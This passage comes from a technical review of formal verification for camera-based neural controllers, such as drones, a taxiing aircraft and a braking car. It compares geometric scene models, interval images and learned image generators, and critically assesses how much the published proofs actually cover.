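The test vehicle was a simulated quadcopter that follows a road. Its network, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, receives a 49×49-pixel colour picture and chooses between left, straight and right. The drone started somewhere in a cube with 1 cm sides and had to fly 9.5 m without hitting anything. The researchers' tool, AirVerif, proved safety in scenes with 36 to 636 triangle edges, taking 3 to 40 minutes with the grouped version. In a scene with 786 edges, its solver timed out on the full cube, but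 AirVerif proved safety for a quarter of the cube in 16 minutes.

Habeeb and colleagues also compared a search based on these regions with random simulation in nine scenes where collisions were possible. Simulation found no collision in seven of the scenes within 30 minutes, while the region-based search found at least one in all nine, after 27 to 709 seconds. In the other two scenes, where collisions were more common, simulation was faster and found more of them. Simulation can therefore miss the few positions that lead to a crash, even in a starting cube of 1 cm.

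However, the large regions come from the way the program draws. A camera that averages light over each pixel gives a mixed colour where an edge crosses a pixel, and even a small movement changes that colour. In the dark car example, the pixel on the edge changes by one grey level every 1.25 mm, so the regions would be about 1/200 of the 25 cm calculated above, even with a single edge in the picture.

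### A range of colours for each pixel

In complex scenes, listing every picture takes too long. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) encloses all pictures taken from a region in one interval image, which stores the lowest and highest values of red, green and blue for each pixel. These are again pixel ranges, but geometry determines their widths. A range has zero width if the pixel shows the same surface from everywhere in the region, and is wide if an edge may cross the pixel.

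The program first calculates which pixels each triangle can cover and at what distance. It then combines the triangles, leaving out those that are certainly hidden. Habeeb and colleagues illustrate this with a red triangle in front of a green one on a white background. One pixel shows the red triangle from every camera position, at a distance of 10 to 10.5, while the green triangle is at least 20 away. The program therefore ignores the green triangle, and the pixel is exactly red. Another pixel can be red, green or white, depending on the camera's position. Red is (255, 0, 0), green is (0, 255, 0) and white is (255, 255, 255), so each of the three colour values ranges from 0 to 255. The interval image therefore allows this pixel to have any colour, including blue, which doesn't occur in the scene.

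The program then uses α,β-CROWN to determine which commands the network can give for the interval image. If there are two or three, the program moves the whole region according to each command in turn. When a path hits a triangle, the program returns to the starting region, cuts it into smaller pieces and computes new interval images for them to check whether the collision is real. As a last resort, it divides the pieces into regions in which every point produces the same image. Habeeb and colleagues prove that this procedure is sound and complete.

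They implemented it in a tool called CamVerif and compared it with AirVerif. The table shows some of the safe scenes. Each step offers three commands, and the last column gives the number of commands that CamVerif could rule out from the interval images. The route was 6.5 m long for "Buildings" and "Pine trees" and 10.5 m for the others.

| Scene | Edges | AirVerif | CamVerif | Commands ruled out |
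|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple road | 36 | 3 min | 3 min | 24 of 36 |
| Road with more obstacles | 636 | 28 min | 4.8 h | 121 of 435 |
| Buildings | 5,187 | no result | 48 min | 23 of 36 |
| Pine trees | 11,091 | no result | 64 min | 18 of 27 |
| Warehouse | 50,376 | no result | 36 h | 81 of 654 |
| London, first map | 68,400 | no result | 82 h | 0 of 1,209 |
| London, second map | 95,850 | no result | 76 h | 5 of 1,191 |

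CamVerif finished 28 runs, and AirVerif got stuck in 13 of them. For "Buildings", AirVerif ran for more than nine hours on the starting cube alone and found only some of its regions, while CamVerif computed the cube's interval image in three minutes. Interval images make it possible to analyze larger scenes.

The last column shows, however, that the two London results depend little on the camera and the network. On the first map, CamVerif never ruled out a command, so it followed left, straight and right at every step and found that none of the routes hits anything. The proof is valid, but it would also hold for a drone that chose its commands at random. On the second map, the camera and the network mattered for only 5 of 1,191 commands. With tens of thousands of edges in the scene, the interval images seem to have been too wide for CamVerif to narrow down the network's decisions. The results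 for "Pine trees" and "Buildings" are more meaningful because CamVerif could determine the command at almost every step.

The routes are also short. On the simple road, the drone takes only 12 pictures before it reaches the target. When Habeeb and colleagues extended the route to 25.5 m in five scenes, CamVerif produced no verdict within 20 hours in any of them. Most proofs also start from a cube with 1 cm sides, and a starting region of one cubic metre contains a million of these. At three minutes per cube, covering that region would take almost six years on one computer even in the simplest scene, although many computers could share the work.

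### Bounds that move with the object

An interval image doesn't record how pixel values depend on each other. For example, when a white spot one pixel wide slides from one pixel to the next on a black background, the two pixels have the values 1 − x and x, where x is the spot's position between 0 and 1. Each value can be anything from 0 to 1, so the interval image also includes a picture with no spot and a picture with two. If the tool instead stores the values as formulas in x, their sum is always 1, which excludes both false pictures.

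Estornell and colleagues use formulas of this kind. They treat the picture as a stack of cut-outs, one for each object, and specify how the system's state moves each cut-out. For example, the angle of a robot arm determines how far the arm's cut-out is rotated. An existing method called DeepG then gives each pixel of the rotated cut-out a lower and an upper bound of the form w·x + b, where x is the angle.

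The cut-outs have to go back into one picture. With a single object O in front of a background B, the value of a pixel is

(1 − m) · B + m · O

The mask m is 1 where the object covers the pixel, 0 where it does not, and between 0 and 1 at the object's edge. Both m and O depend on the state, and their product is not linear. Linear bound propagation, the technique behind α,β-CROWN, bounds the product above and below with linear formulas. The same technique carries these bounds through the controller to give a range of commands. Applying the equations of motion to that range gives a set that contains all possible next states.

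This approach lets different objects move differently, whereas DeepG alone applies one movement to the whole image. Estornell and colleagues tested it on three standard control problems: CartPole, where a cart balances a pole; Pendulum, where a motor controls a swinging rod; and Acrobot, where two linked arms swing from a fixed point. The controllers were fully connected six-layer networks that took colour images of up to 100×100 pixels. Bounding the image took 0.12 seconds for a 10×10 image of Pendulum and 26.2 seconds for a 100×100 image of Acrobot. These times exclude analysis of the controller.

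Estornell and colleagues computed reachable sets over several time steps and compared them with simulated states, but did not use them to prove a safety property. The gap between the sets and the simulated states widened with every step, and for Acrobot it widened fastest with 100×100 images. Larger images may be harder to bound, but each image size had its own controller, so differences between the controllers could also explain the faster widening.

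The three problems suit the method because a stationary viewer sees flat objects turn and slide within the picture. In a vehicle's camera images, most of the scene moves at once, objects grow as they come closer, and new sides of them come into view. Scaling the cut-out can reproduce the growth, but rotating or scaling a car's rear view cannot show its side.

### A tolerance in metres

Geometry can also help specify what the network should output. A vehicle needs a position estimate that is accurate to within some distance.

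*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) verifies a network that finds 23 points on a parked airplane in a 64×64-pixel colour image. For each point, the network outputs a heatmap, an image whose brightest pixel marks the estimated location. A separate program can use these estimates and the points' known positions on the airplane to calculate the airplane's position and orientation relative to the camera. The standard tolerance allows errors of up to 10° about each axis in orientation, and up to 4 m in two directions and 20 m in the third in position.

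Luo and Liu translate this tolerance into linear inequalities on the errors of all 23 points together. Earlier methods gave each point its own limit, which had to be strict enough to exclude the worst combination of errors. The joint inequalities exclude only combinations that exceed the tolerance. The verification tool computes an over-approximation of all possible heatmaps, and a solver searches it for a set of brightest pixels that violates the inequalities. If there is none, the property holds.

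The researchers pasted objects such as people and vehicles into the pictures and verified all blends between the original and altered versions. With one object that didn't overlap the airplane, they proved 199 of 200 cases at the standard tolerance, while an earlier method that treats each point separately proved 95. At half the tolerance, they proved 196 of 198, and the earlier method proved none. At a tenth of the tolerance, they proved only 10 of 97, although random tests found no violation in 86 of these cases. With four objects that overlapped the airplane, they proved 65 of 126 at the standard tolerance. Average times ranged from 9 to 253 seconds per image.

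This requirement is closer than a fixed class label to what a landing or docking system needs, but the proofs remain open-loop. The camera never moves, and the blends include pictures of half-transparent people instead of views from nearby positions. Luo and Liu's proof is sound for the 23 points, but they translate the tolerance with a linear approximation, so the limits in degrees and metres hold only approximately. Even a tenth of the standard tolerance allows an error of 2 m in one direction, which would be a lot for a car that has to stop in front of an obstacle.

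### What the scene model must contain

If the image calculation is sound, a geometric proof holds for every position in the starting region. Its weakness is that it needs a complete description of the scene. This is feasible for a runway, whose markings have standard dimensions, or for a warehouse that the operator owns. For a test track, Habeeb and colleagues suggest building the triangles from measurements of the real place, a technique known as urban reconstruction. But the braking car has to stop for any vehicle in its way, and nobody can list the triangles of every possible vehicle in advance.

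The scene must also be static. AirVerif and CamVerif include no other traffic, and their camera always faces the same way, even when the drone flies 30° to the left or right. If the camera could turn freely, the positions and angles that produce the same image would no longer form a polyhedron. Habeeb et al. (2023) propose letting the orientation change only by known amounts between steps, so that each region still has a single orientation.

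The modelled surfaces are much simpler than real ones. NNLander-VeriF models only black and white, and the published procedure for interval images gives every triangle the colour of its first corner, so it suits scenes in which each triangle has a single colour. None of the closed-loop experiments includes shadows, reflections, blur, noise or changes in exposure. Adding a margin to every pixel range could allow for some of these effects, but it would widen the interval images, which were already too wide to be useful in the London scenes.

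Habeeb and colleagues cite track tests by Daniel Fremont and colleagues as evidence that results from synthetic scenes carry over to real ones. Of the runs that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on a real track, and 62.5% of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track. These results are encouraging for a simulator used in testing, but they are a problem for a proof, because about one in fifteen runs that were safe in simulation was unsafe in reality. Learned image generators are meant to narrow this gap by taking the appearance of the scene from recorded pictures, but their users no longer know exactly which pictures the generators leave out.

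## Can a learned image generator stand in for the camera?

A learned generator is trained on recorded pictures, each labelled with the state in which the camera took it, so it doesn't need the list of surfaces that a geometric camera model requires. It can produce a picture for any state in the recorded range, and verification tools can analyse it together with the controller because both are networks. Katz and colleagues used such a generator in 2021 to prove closed-loop properties of the taxiing aircraft.

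### Four numbers in place of 128 pixels

The generator G takes four inputs. Two are the aircraft's state variables, cross-track position p and heading error θ. The other two, z₁ and z₂, are latents, which represent variation the state does not determine. Here, that variation is mainly the aircraft's position along the runway.

G outputs an 8×16 image, which is exactly what the perception network C takes as input. Joining the two networks gives

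(p̂, θ̂) = C( G(p, θ, z₁, z₂) )

The inputs of the joined network form a simple box, with one range each for p, θ, z₁ and z₂, so nobody has to define the possible runway images pixel by pixel. Closed-loop methods for controllers with a few inputs can therefore take over from there. (The LinearizeNN networks in the 2026 competition have the same structure.)

As with any camera surrogate, the proof covers only the images G can produce. A generator used for verification therefore has to produce every kind of image that can occur, and it isn't enough for each image to look real.

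### Training the generator

Katz and colleagues trained G as part of a conditional generative adversarial network, or cGAN. In a cGAN, a second network, the discriminator D, receives an image and a state and estimates the probability that the image comes from the training data. The two networks train against each other. D learns to tell recorded images from generated ones, while G learns to make the average of

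log(1 − D(G(s, z), s))

as small as possible, which happens when D takes its images for recorded ones. "Conditional" means that both networks also receive the state s, so a convincing runway seen from the wrong position doesn't count as a success.

The training data were 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The researchers placed the aircraft at random positions along a 200 m stretch of one runway, up to 11 m from the centreline and with heading errors of up to 30°. They reduced each image to 8×16 grey pixels in the same way as for the perception network.

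The first generator was a standard convolutional network. It produced images close to the recorded ones, but most verification tools needed fully connected layers with ReLUs. The researchers therefore used distillation, which means training a smaller network to copy a larger one. The smaller network had four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs. They trained it to minimize the pixel differences between its images and the larger network's for the same inputs, with a small reward for images that D rated as real. The joined network has 1,056 ReLUs, all but 32 of them in the camera surrogate.

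They also tried training the small network directly against D, without copying. The resulting network seemed to generate only stretches of runway between two dashes. This is a common failure of adversarial training called mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image that fool the discriminator. D scores one image at a time, so it can't detect that a whole kind of image is missing. A proof based on this generator would not have covered images with a dash in view.

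### From steering angles to a map of the runway

To build the proof, Katz and colleagues divided the states into a 128 × 128 grid of 16,384 cells. If the grid covers the same range as the training images, each cell is about 17 cm wide and spans about half a degree of heading. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering angles the controller can choose for any state in the cell and any permitted latents.

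They used a version of DeepZ, the zonotope method, inside a branch and bound search that splits the inputs instead of the neurons. When the bounds for a box are too loose, the search cuts the box in two and bounds each part, until it has found the optimum to within 0.0001. This is practical with four inputs, but halving the range of each of 128 pixels once would give 2^128 boxes.

During training, the latents ranged from −1 to 1. The researchers found from the first verification results that the generator often produced visibly flawed images near the ends of this range, so they restricted both latents to between −0.8 and 0.8. This removed 36% of the latent square but, by their measure, hardly reduced the generator's coverage of the training images. A latent has no natural limits, so someone has to choose them, and the choice affects both what the proof covers and whether it succeeds.

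The steering range and the equations of motion then give ranges for the next position and heading. These two ranges form a rectangle, and every cell it touches counts as reachable.

For example, suppose the step is one second and the network's estimates are always exact. From the cell with p between 4.98 and 5.16 m and θ between 0° and 0.47°, the next position lies between 4.98 and 5.20 m and the next heading between −4.03° and −3.22°. These ranges form a rectangle that touches two columns and three rows of the grid, so six cells count as reachable. The states the aircraft can actually reach would fill less than two thirds of one cell. Most of the surplus comes from rounding up to whole cells and from ignoring how position and heading depend on each other. A real network adds more, because its estimates also vary with the latents.

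The first property was that the aircraft never leaves the runway. The researchers marked all cells more than 10 m from the centreline, then repeatedly marked every cell from which a marked cell was reachable, until there were none left to add. The unmarked cells were proved safe. These included every position on the runway, provided the heading error was reasonably small. The undecided cells on the runway were near its edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn.

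The second property was that the controller guides the aircraft to the centre. Starting from all positions on the runway and heading errors of up to 10°, the reachable set shrank to a small region around the centreline and stopped changing after 16 seconds. Once a step adds no new cells, no later step can add any, so the guarantee holds for as long as the aircraft keeps taxiing. The second property doesn't imply the first, because an aircraft can leave the runway briefly before returning to the centre.

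### Testing whether the generator covers the recorded images

For each training image, Katz and colleagues used a verification tool to search for the closest image that G can produce. They measured closeness by Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. The share of training images with a generated image within a chosen distance is a measure of recall, or how well G covers the recorded images.

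The copied generator did clearly better than the one with mode collapse. Its worst match, for a state near the limit of the grid, showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The collapsed generator's worst match lacked large parts of a dash. The researchers also simulated taxi runs from nine starting positions, once with X-Plane's images and once with generated ones. The paths and the errors in the network's estimates looked similar.

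Recall is useful for comparing generators, but it is hard to say what distance is small enough. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. Julian and colleagues steered the aircraft off the taxiway with disturbances that had a distance of at most 0.035 × √128, or about 0.4, so an image can be close to a generated one by this measure and still have a harmful effect. The test also used the generator's training images, so it doesn't show how well the generator covers new ones.

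Geometry also prevents G from producing most camera images. G has four inputs, so its outputs form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. If every pixel has a little independent noise, the image almost certainly lies off this surface. Letting each pixel of the generated image vary slightly could cover the noise, but that adds 128 inputs to the problem again. The researchers left this combination to future work, along with other weather conditions and times of day. Their "true" images came from a simulator, so the proof relies on an approximation of simulated images, which themselves approximate views of a real runway.

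### Grouping images by the action they require

A variational autoencoder is another kind of generator. Its encoder compresses an image into a few latents, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training minimizes the rebuilding error plus a penalty that keeps the latents close to a chosen probability distribution. Because of the penalty, similar images tend to get similar latents.

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, train such a network on front-camera images from the driving simulator CARLA. The simulator records each image together with the control action taken, such as a steering command. Their method, SEVIN, then works as follows:

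1. It selects the images that belong to a range of actions, for example steering commands from 0.02 to 0.20.
2. It samples latents that belong to these images, 1,000 in the published example, and keeps to within two standard deviations of the group's mean.
3. It forms the convex hull of the samples and enlarges it slightly in all directions.
4. It joins the decoder to the controller and uses α,β-CROWN to check whether the command stays in the chosen range for every point of the hull.

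To cover bad conditions, Parameshwaran and Wang add copies of the images with the brightness raised or lowered by up to 0.2 or with motion blur of varying strength. Each copy keeps the original's action, since the car should steer the same way in dim light. They train a separate autoencoder for each kind of change, so its latents also encode the image's brightness or blur.

An advantage over a cGAN is that the encoder finds latents for a recorded image directly, whereas Katz and colleagues had to solve an optimization problem for every image. One can then rebuild the image and measure the error. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that rebuilding an image changes the controller's command only slightly, and they aim for a change of about 1%. That change can be measured only on recorded images.

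The convex hull is a weaker part of the argument. Parameshwaran and Wang state that every point in it decodes to an image that calls for an action in the same range, but this doesn't follow, because the decoder isn't linear. If the latents of gentle right turns form a horseshoe around those of straight driving, the hull of the right turns also contains latents that decode to images of a straight road. A controller that correctly drives straight there would fail the check. If a controller passes, its commands stay within the range for every image decoded from the hull, but that range may be wrong for some of those images.

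SEVIN's analysis also ends at the controller. It has no equations of motion, and its latents don't include position or speed as separate inputs, so it can't determine which latents correspond to the car's next state. Its results are open-loop, although they cover image changes that are more natural than shifting every pixel by up to a fixed ε.

### A generator without latents

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the latent variables from the image generator in *Deterministic World Model for Closed-loop Verification of End-to-End Vision-based Controller*. Their generator computes exactly one image for each state, so all variation in a set of images comes from uncertainty about the state.

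They argue that a latent helps a generator produce varied images but makes verification harder. The latent has no physical meaning, so it is unclear which range to allow, and a wide range lets the generator produce far more images than the system ever does. In their pendulum example, a cGAN with two latents between −0.1 and 0.1 gave much wider pixel ranges than their own generator for the same narrow range of angles and speeds. Changing the latents could move the pendulum in the image even when its angle was fixed, and background pixels that should have been 0 had bounds of 5 to 10.

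The generator produces 96×96-pixel greyscale images. It is trained to minimize a sum of two errors. The first is the pixel error, with extra weight on dark pixels because the important objects in these scenes are darker than the background. The second is the difference between the controller's commands for the generated and the recorded image. It is included because an object slightly out of place may change the command even when the image looks nearly perfect. Since this error depends on the controller, a new controller would require retraining the generator, or at least checking it again.

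For the proof, Geng and colleagues, including Hoang-Dung Tran, use StarV to pass star sets through the generator and the controller, which gives a range of commands. A second tool, PyBDR, applies the equations of motion and returns a range for each state variable. These ranges form the starting box for the next step. Replacing the set with a box at every step discards the dependencies between variables, as the grid does in the taxiing study.

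The tests covered CartPole, Pendulum, a braking car and MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. The task was to reach a goal after 20 steps, or after ten for the braking car, whose goal was to avoid hitting the obstacle. Each test divided the starting states into a uniform grid and simulated 100 starts per cell. A cell counts as successful if all 100 runs reached the goal. For each generator, the table shows how many of the successful cells were also proved to reach the goal.

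| Benchmark | Cells in total | Proved with a cGAN | Proved without latents | Without latents, after allowing for image errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3,600 | 76.4% | 85.2% | 13.0% |
| MountainCar | 6,400 | 0% | 96.4% | 94.1% |
| Pendulum | 5,000 | 76.2% | 92.9% | 64.6% |
| Braking car | 1,600 | 0% | 96.9% | 96.9% |

The two zeros are based on Geng and colleagues' report that the cGAN's reachable sets grew until the method labelled every cell unsafe. They also report perfect recall for the cGAN in these two cases, which would mean the opposite if they calculated recall the same way as for their own generator. The comparison is therefore clearer for CartPole and Pendulum, where the method proved a respectable share of the cells safe using the cGAN.

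The generator without latents never led to a proof for a cell in which a simulated run had failed. But the benchmarks suit this generator, because in CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum a program draws the picture from the state alone, so a latent would have nothing to represent. The braking result may also depend little on the camera. The car starts 6.0 to 6.4 m from the obstacle at 6.0 to 6.4 m/s, and about half of the cells succeed. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, as in a four-dimensional version of the benchmark, ten steps take one second, and about half of the cells would succeed even if the car never braked.

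### Measuring how far the generator leads the system astray

The last column of the table includes a correction for the generator's errors. Geng and colleagues run the system twice from the same random starting state, once with the original images and once with generated ones, and record the largest distance between the two paths. After k such pairs of runs, they sort the distances and take the one at position

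r = ⌈(k + 1) · 0.95⌉

With 99 pairs, this is the 95th smallest. With fewer than 19 pairs, r exceeds k and there is no finite bound. This statistical method, called conformal prediction, turns errors measured on a sample into a bound for new cases from the same distribution. A new run from a random starting state stays within the bound with at least 95% probability. The method needs no assumption about why the images differ, so the bound covers blurred details, sensor noise and errors that build up over many steps.

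To transfer the proof to the original system, Geng and colleagues enlarge the final reachable set by this bound and check whether it still lies inside the goal. For CartPole, the bound is 0.093. The distance adds up the errors of all state variables, but the correction applies the total to each variable, including the pole's angle in radians. This widens the angle range by 5.3° on either side. The goal permits only 12° to either side, so the uncorrected range must stay within 6.7°, which explains why so few CartPole cells pass. For the braking car, the bound is only 0.007, and the correction does not change the result.

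The cGAN's bounds are larger in all four benchmarks. For CartPole, its bound of 1.472 radians, or 84°, is seven times the permitted angle, so no cell could pass after the correction. Removing the latents reduced the bound to 0.111, and adding the command error to training reduced it to 0.093.

The 95% applies to a starting state drawn at random from the whole initial region, not to each cell separately. The exceptions could all lie close together, and 5% of the CartPole grid is 180 cells. The guarantee also covers only conditions like those in the sample runs, so if all of those runs took place in clear weather, it does not cover fog.

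Another limitation is that the researchers enlarge only the last reachable set. That is enough for a goal at the end of the run, and for the braking car as long as it doesn't reverse, because its distance to the obstacle then only shrinks. A property that has to hold throughout the run, such as staying on a runway, would need the correction at every step.

The computation is slow even without latents. The braking grid covers only 40 cm of distance and 0.4 m/s of speed, but ten steps took 13.5 hours on 64 processor cores. At the same rate, a region of 60 m by 30 m/s would take about 17 years. A uniform grid uses small cells even where larger ones would be enough, so splitting only the cells whose range of commands is too wide could save much of this time.

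### How many latents a generator needs

A generator without latents cannot represent two different images of the same state. Suppose a pixel on the runway has a brightness of 0.9 when it shows a painted dash and 0.3 when it shows a gap, and both are equally common at a given position and heading. A generator trained to minimize squared error outputs the average, 0.6, which the camera never records. A proof about the network's response to this grey smear doesn't cover its response to a dash or a gap. The conformal bound would include the resulting error, but if the two images lead to different commands, the bound may be too large for a proof.

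One latent variable that moves the pixel between 0.3 and 0.9 would cover both images and everything in between, but the proof would then have to allow for a dash that appears and disappears at random from one step to the next. The reachable set therefore grows even when the state is known exactly.

Latents also add to the computation. If a tool has to cut each input into ten parts to get useful bounds, two state variables need 100 boxes, and two additional latents raise this to 10,000. With eight latents instead of two, as in one of Parameshwaran and Wang's autoencoders, the total would be ten billion. Branch and bound usually needs far fewer boxes because it splits only where necessary, but the number still tends to grow quickly with each added input.

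The generator needs no latent variable for uncertainty that doesn't directly affect the image. In the four-dimensional braking benchmark, Geng and colleagues also treat brake strength and the car's deceleration without braking as unknown. The generator still receives only distance and speed, because worn brakes affect the camera's view only by changing the car's later distance.

For uncertainty that does show in the image, an input with a physical meaning may be better than a latent. In the taxiing example, the generator could take the aircraft's position along the runway as an input. That position would have a known range and change according to the equations of motion, so the dashes could no longer come and go at random. Geng and colleagues likewise suggest adding inputs that people can interpret, because their generator handles cluttered backgrounds, several moving objects and large changes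 in lighting poorly. Brightness or the angle of the sun could be such inputs, but the appearance of the car ahead would be much harder to describe this way.

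## What has been proved about a car that brakes by camera?

Closed-loop proofs with generated images have come furthest for the braking car. Its perception network estimates the distance d from a generated image, and a second network chooses the braking command u from this estimate and the speed. At 20 commands per second, a run can take 238 steps, so even a small over-approximation at each step can grow large enough to make a proof fail.

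### How one step widens the set

Suppose the car is 20 to 20.6 m from the obstacle and moving at 10 to 10.3 m/s, and an analysis of the networks shows that u lies between 0.4 and 0.6. By the plant's equations, the car then decelerates at 4.69 to 5.77 m/s². After one step of 0.05 seconds, the ranges are

d′ from 20 − 0.05 · 10.3 = 19.485 to 20.6 − 0.05 · 10 = 20.1

v′ from 10 − 0.05 · 5.77 = 9.7115 to 10.3 − 0.05 · 4.69 = 10.0655

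The width of the speed range has grown from 0.3 to 0.354 m/s. If the command stayed this uncertain and the analysis kept only separate ranges after each step, the speed range would widen by 0.054 m/s every time, or about 12.9 m/s over 238 steps. This car would stop after at most 44 steps, but by then the range would have widened by 2.4 m/s, almost a quarter of the starting speed.

Some of this growth may be real. If the lighting can push the command to 0.4 or 0.6 in any state, one run may brake gently throughout and another firmly, and their speeds really do drift apart. But the command may also be uncertain only because the state is. Suppose the controller brakes harder the faster the car goes, with u = 0.4 at 10 m/s, u = 0.6 at 10.3 m/s and a straight line in between. Inserting this into the plant's equation gives

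v′ = 0.82 v + 1.5655

The new speeds lie between 9.7655 and 10.0115 m/s, so the range shrinks by 0.054 m/s. A method that first computes the range of u and then applies the plant's equations would show the range growing by that amount, because it combines the highest speed with the gentlest braking.

The critical corner of the box for a collision has the shortest distance and the highest speed. Propagating this corner through the plant's equations adds no surplus. The surplus comes from the command, because the analysis has to assume the lowest u anywhere in the box, which probably occurs at the opposite corner, where the car is slow and far away.

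### Cells in which the camera makes no difference

Cai and colleagues divide the starting states into 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. The images can affect the verdict in only about 2,900 of these cells. Without braking, the car still loses 2.53 m/s every second, so from a speed of v it rolls about v²/5.06 metres before it stops, or 20 m from 10 m/s. In roughly 3,770 cells, every car would therefore stop in time without braking. Another 3,300 or so contain at least one car that hits the obstacle even at full braking, so no controller could make them safe.

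### Joining several steps into one network

Cai and colleagues distinguish two sources of surplus. One-step error arises when a method treats the networks and the plant separately, as in the example above. Multi-step error arises when the method rounds the result up to whole grid cells before the next step, as Katz and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft.

To address one-step error, they compose the generator, the perception network, the controller and the plant's equations into a single function f that maps the state s and the latents z to the next state. The braking car's equations are linear, so they become one more affine layer at the end of the network. A verification tool can then bound the next state directly and keep the link between speed and braking.

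Their remedy for multi-step error is unrolling. They place several copies of f one after another and round only at the end. For three steps, the tool analyses

f( f( f(s, z₁), z₂ ), z₃ )

Each copy has its own latents because the surroundings may change between images. The three-step network has 14 inputs, which are two state variables plus 12 latents, four for each step. The grey version has eight convolutional layers per step, so it has 24 over three steps.

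Composition was harder for the aircraft because its equations contain a sine and a tangent. α,β-CROWN supports both functions, but its first rough bounds on the steering angle went beyond 90°, where the tangent is infinite. Cai and colleagues therefore switched to nnenum, which computes exact star sets for small ReLU networks. They also replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation plus a bound on its error, which, combined with star sets, preserves the link between state and command.

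Starting from a single cell, the reachable set after two control steps contained 55 cells with the method of Katz and colleagues, 40 with composition, and 25 with composition and two unrolled steps. Starting from the whole runway with heading errors of up to 10°, the set stopped changing at 661, 383 and 240 cells respectively. The last of these sets is 64% smaller than the first, which matches the published paper's description of the first as 175% larger than the last.

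On the standard taxiing problem, the old method was already precise enough for a proof. The extra precision mattered when Cai and colleagues made the problem harder. With grid cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less well-trained network, the old method failed but composition alone was enough. But the extended version of their paper reports that the two-step analysis took 3,955 hours of computing time, compared with 51 for the one-step analysis.

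### Why a slower controller was easier to verify

Cai and colleagues first ran 5,000 random simulations of the braking car in each cell and found collisions in 3,463 cells. They then tried to prove the remaining cells safe with α,β-CROWN. When they analyzed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, not even one where the car was almost at rest 60 m from the obstacle.

Rounding explains this failure. A car in the slowest row of cells moves at no more than 0.3 m/s, so it covers at most 1.5 cm in a 0.05-second step. But a car at the near edge of its cell crosses into the next one, so the method marks that whole cell as reachable and starts the next step from there. In the analysis, the car advances 0.6 m per step, which is 12 m/s. It also doesn't stop, because part of the new speed range is still above zero unless the command exceeds about 0.64, and rounding then restores the full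 range of 0 to 0.3 m/s.

With three steps between roundings, the car loses at least 0.38 m/s even without braking, so a car in the slowest row always stops. Sending commands less often has a similar effect because each step lasts longer. The table sorts the results for the grey version by the time between roundings.

| Time between roundings | Commands per second | Steps joined | Cells proved safe |
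|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.10 s | 20 | 2 | 384 |
| 0.10 s | 10 | 1 | 390 |
| 0.15 s | 20 | 3 | 2,669 |
| 0.20 s | 10 | 2 | 2,892 |
| 0.20 s | 5 | 1 | 2,859 |
| 0.30 s | 10 | 3 | 5,739 |
| 0.40 s | 5 | 2 | 5,883 |
| 0.60 s | 5 | 3 | 6,035 |

(The appendix with these counts swaps the labels for 5 and 20 commands per second. The table follows the main text.)

The number of proofs depends almost entirely on the time between roundings. Two joined steps at 20 commands per second give nearly the same result as one step at 10. Slowing control to 5 commands per second makes the car slightly less safe, raising the number of cells with simulated collisions from 3,463 to 3,617, but it reduces the share of undecided cells from 38.7% to 3.5%. A proof for a controller that acts 5 times a second doesn't carry over to one that acts 20 times a second.

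At 20 commands per second, 3,868 cells remained undecided, and the 2,669 proofs may not depend on the camera. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) later checked the undecided cells and found 1,105 that are safe without any braking. By the plant's equations, about 3,770 cells in the whole grid are safe in this way. The other 2,670 or so must be among the cells Cai and colleagues had proved safe, since none of them can contain a collision. So it seems that practically every car covered by the 2,669 proofs would have stopped even if its controller had never braked. But at 10 commands per second, around 2,000 of the 5,739 proofs must depend on what the networks do.

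Cai and colleagues also analysed a colour version at 10 commands per second. Its generator and perception network each contain an attention layer and together have 22 convolutional layers. With three joined steps, the researchers proved 5,707 cells safe and left 7.8% undecided, almost the same as for the grey version. But the analysis took 3,609 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), compared with 374 for the grey version.

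All of these proofs cover very little variation in the images. During training, each of the grey generator's four latents came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but for the proofs, Cai and colleagues limited each to between −0.01 and 0.01. Only about four in a billion random draws have all four latents in this range, so the proofs cover little more than one image per distance.

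### A renderer with the sun as an input

Akinwande and colleagues replace the generator with a small network they call a stochastic world model, whose latents are physical quantities with known limits. In the colour version of the braking car, the only latent is the height of the sun, from 0° at the horizon to 90° overhead. A proof for this full range therefore covers a set of conditions that can be described in physical terms.

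The network turns the state into a 4×4 grid of numbers with 32 channels. Three transposed convolutions enlarge this grid to 32×32, and a final convolution produces the colour image. The sun enters only near the end, where the network changes each value h in a channel to

(1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z)

Here z is the height of the sun, and γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant, which the network learns separately for each channel. The same γ and β apply at every position in a channel, so the sun's height can make patterns brighter, darker or fainter but cannot move them. The state determines where the car ahead appears.

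Nearly all of these operations are easy to bound. The exception is the product of γ(z) and h, since both can vary. The standard remedy is the McCormick relaxation, which encloses a product xy between flat planes. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the planes are

xy ≥ 0, xy ≥ x + y − 1, xy ≤ x, xy ≤ y

At x = y = 0.5, the bounds on the product xy allow any value from 0 to 0.5, while the real product is 0.25. The renderer multiplies this way only twice, once on the last set of channels and once on the image, so the bounds add little over-approximation.

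Akinwande and colleagues recorded 240 drives (13,056 frames) in the CARLA simulator, with the sun at a fixed height in each drive. They used 150 drives for training, 40 to monitor training and 50 for the final comparison. The renderer has 28,591 parameters, and training took about 30 seconds.

They compared its images with recorded ones by two measures. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared pixel difference, on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images a and b in small windows, here 7×7 pixels:

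SSIM = (2 m_a m_b + c₁)(2 s_ab + c₂) / ((m_a² + m_b² + c₁)(s_a² + s_b² + c₂))

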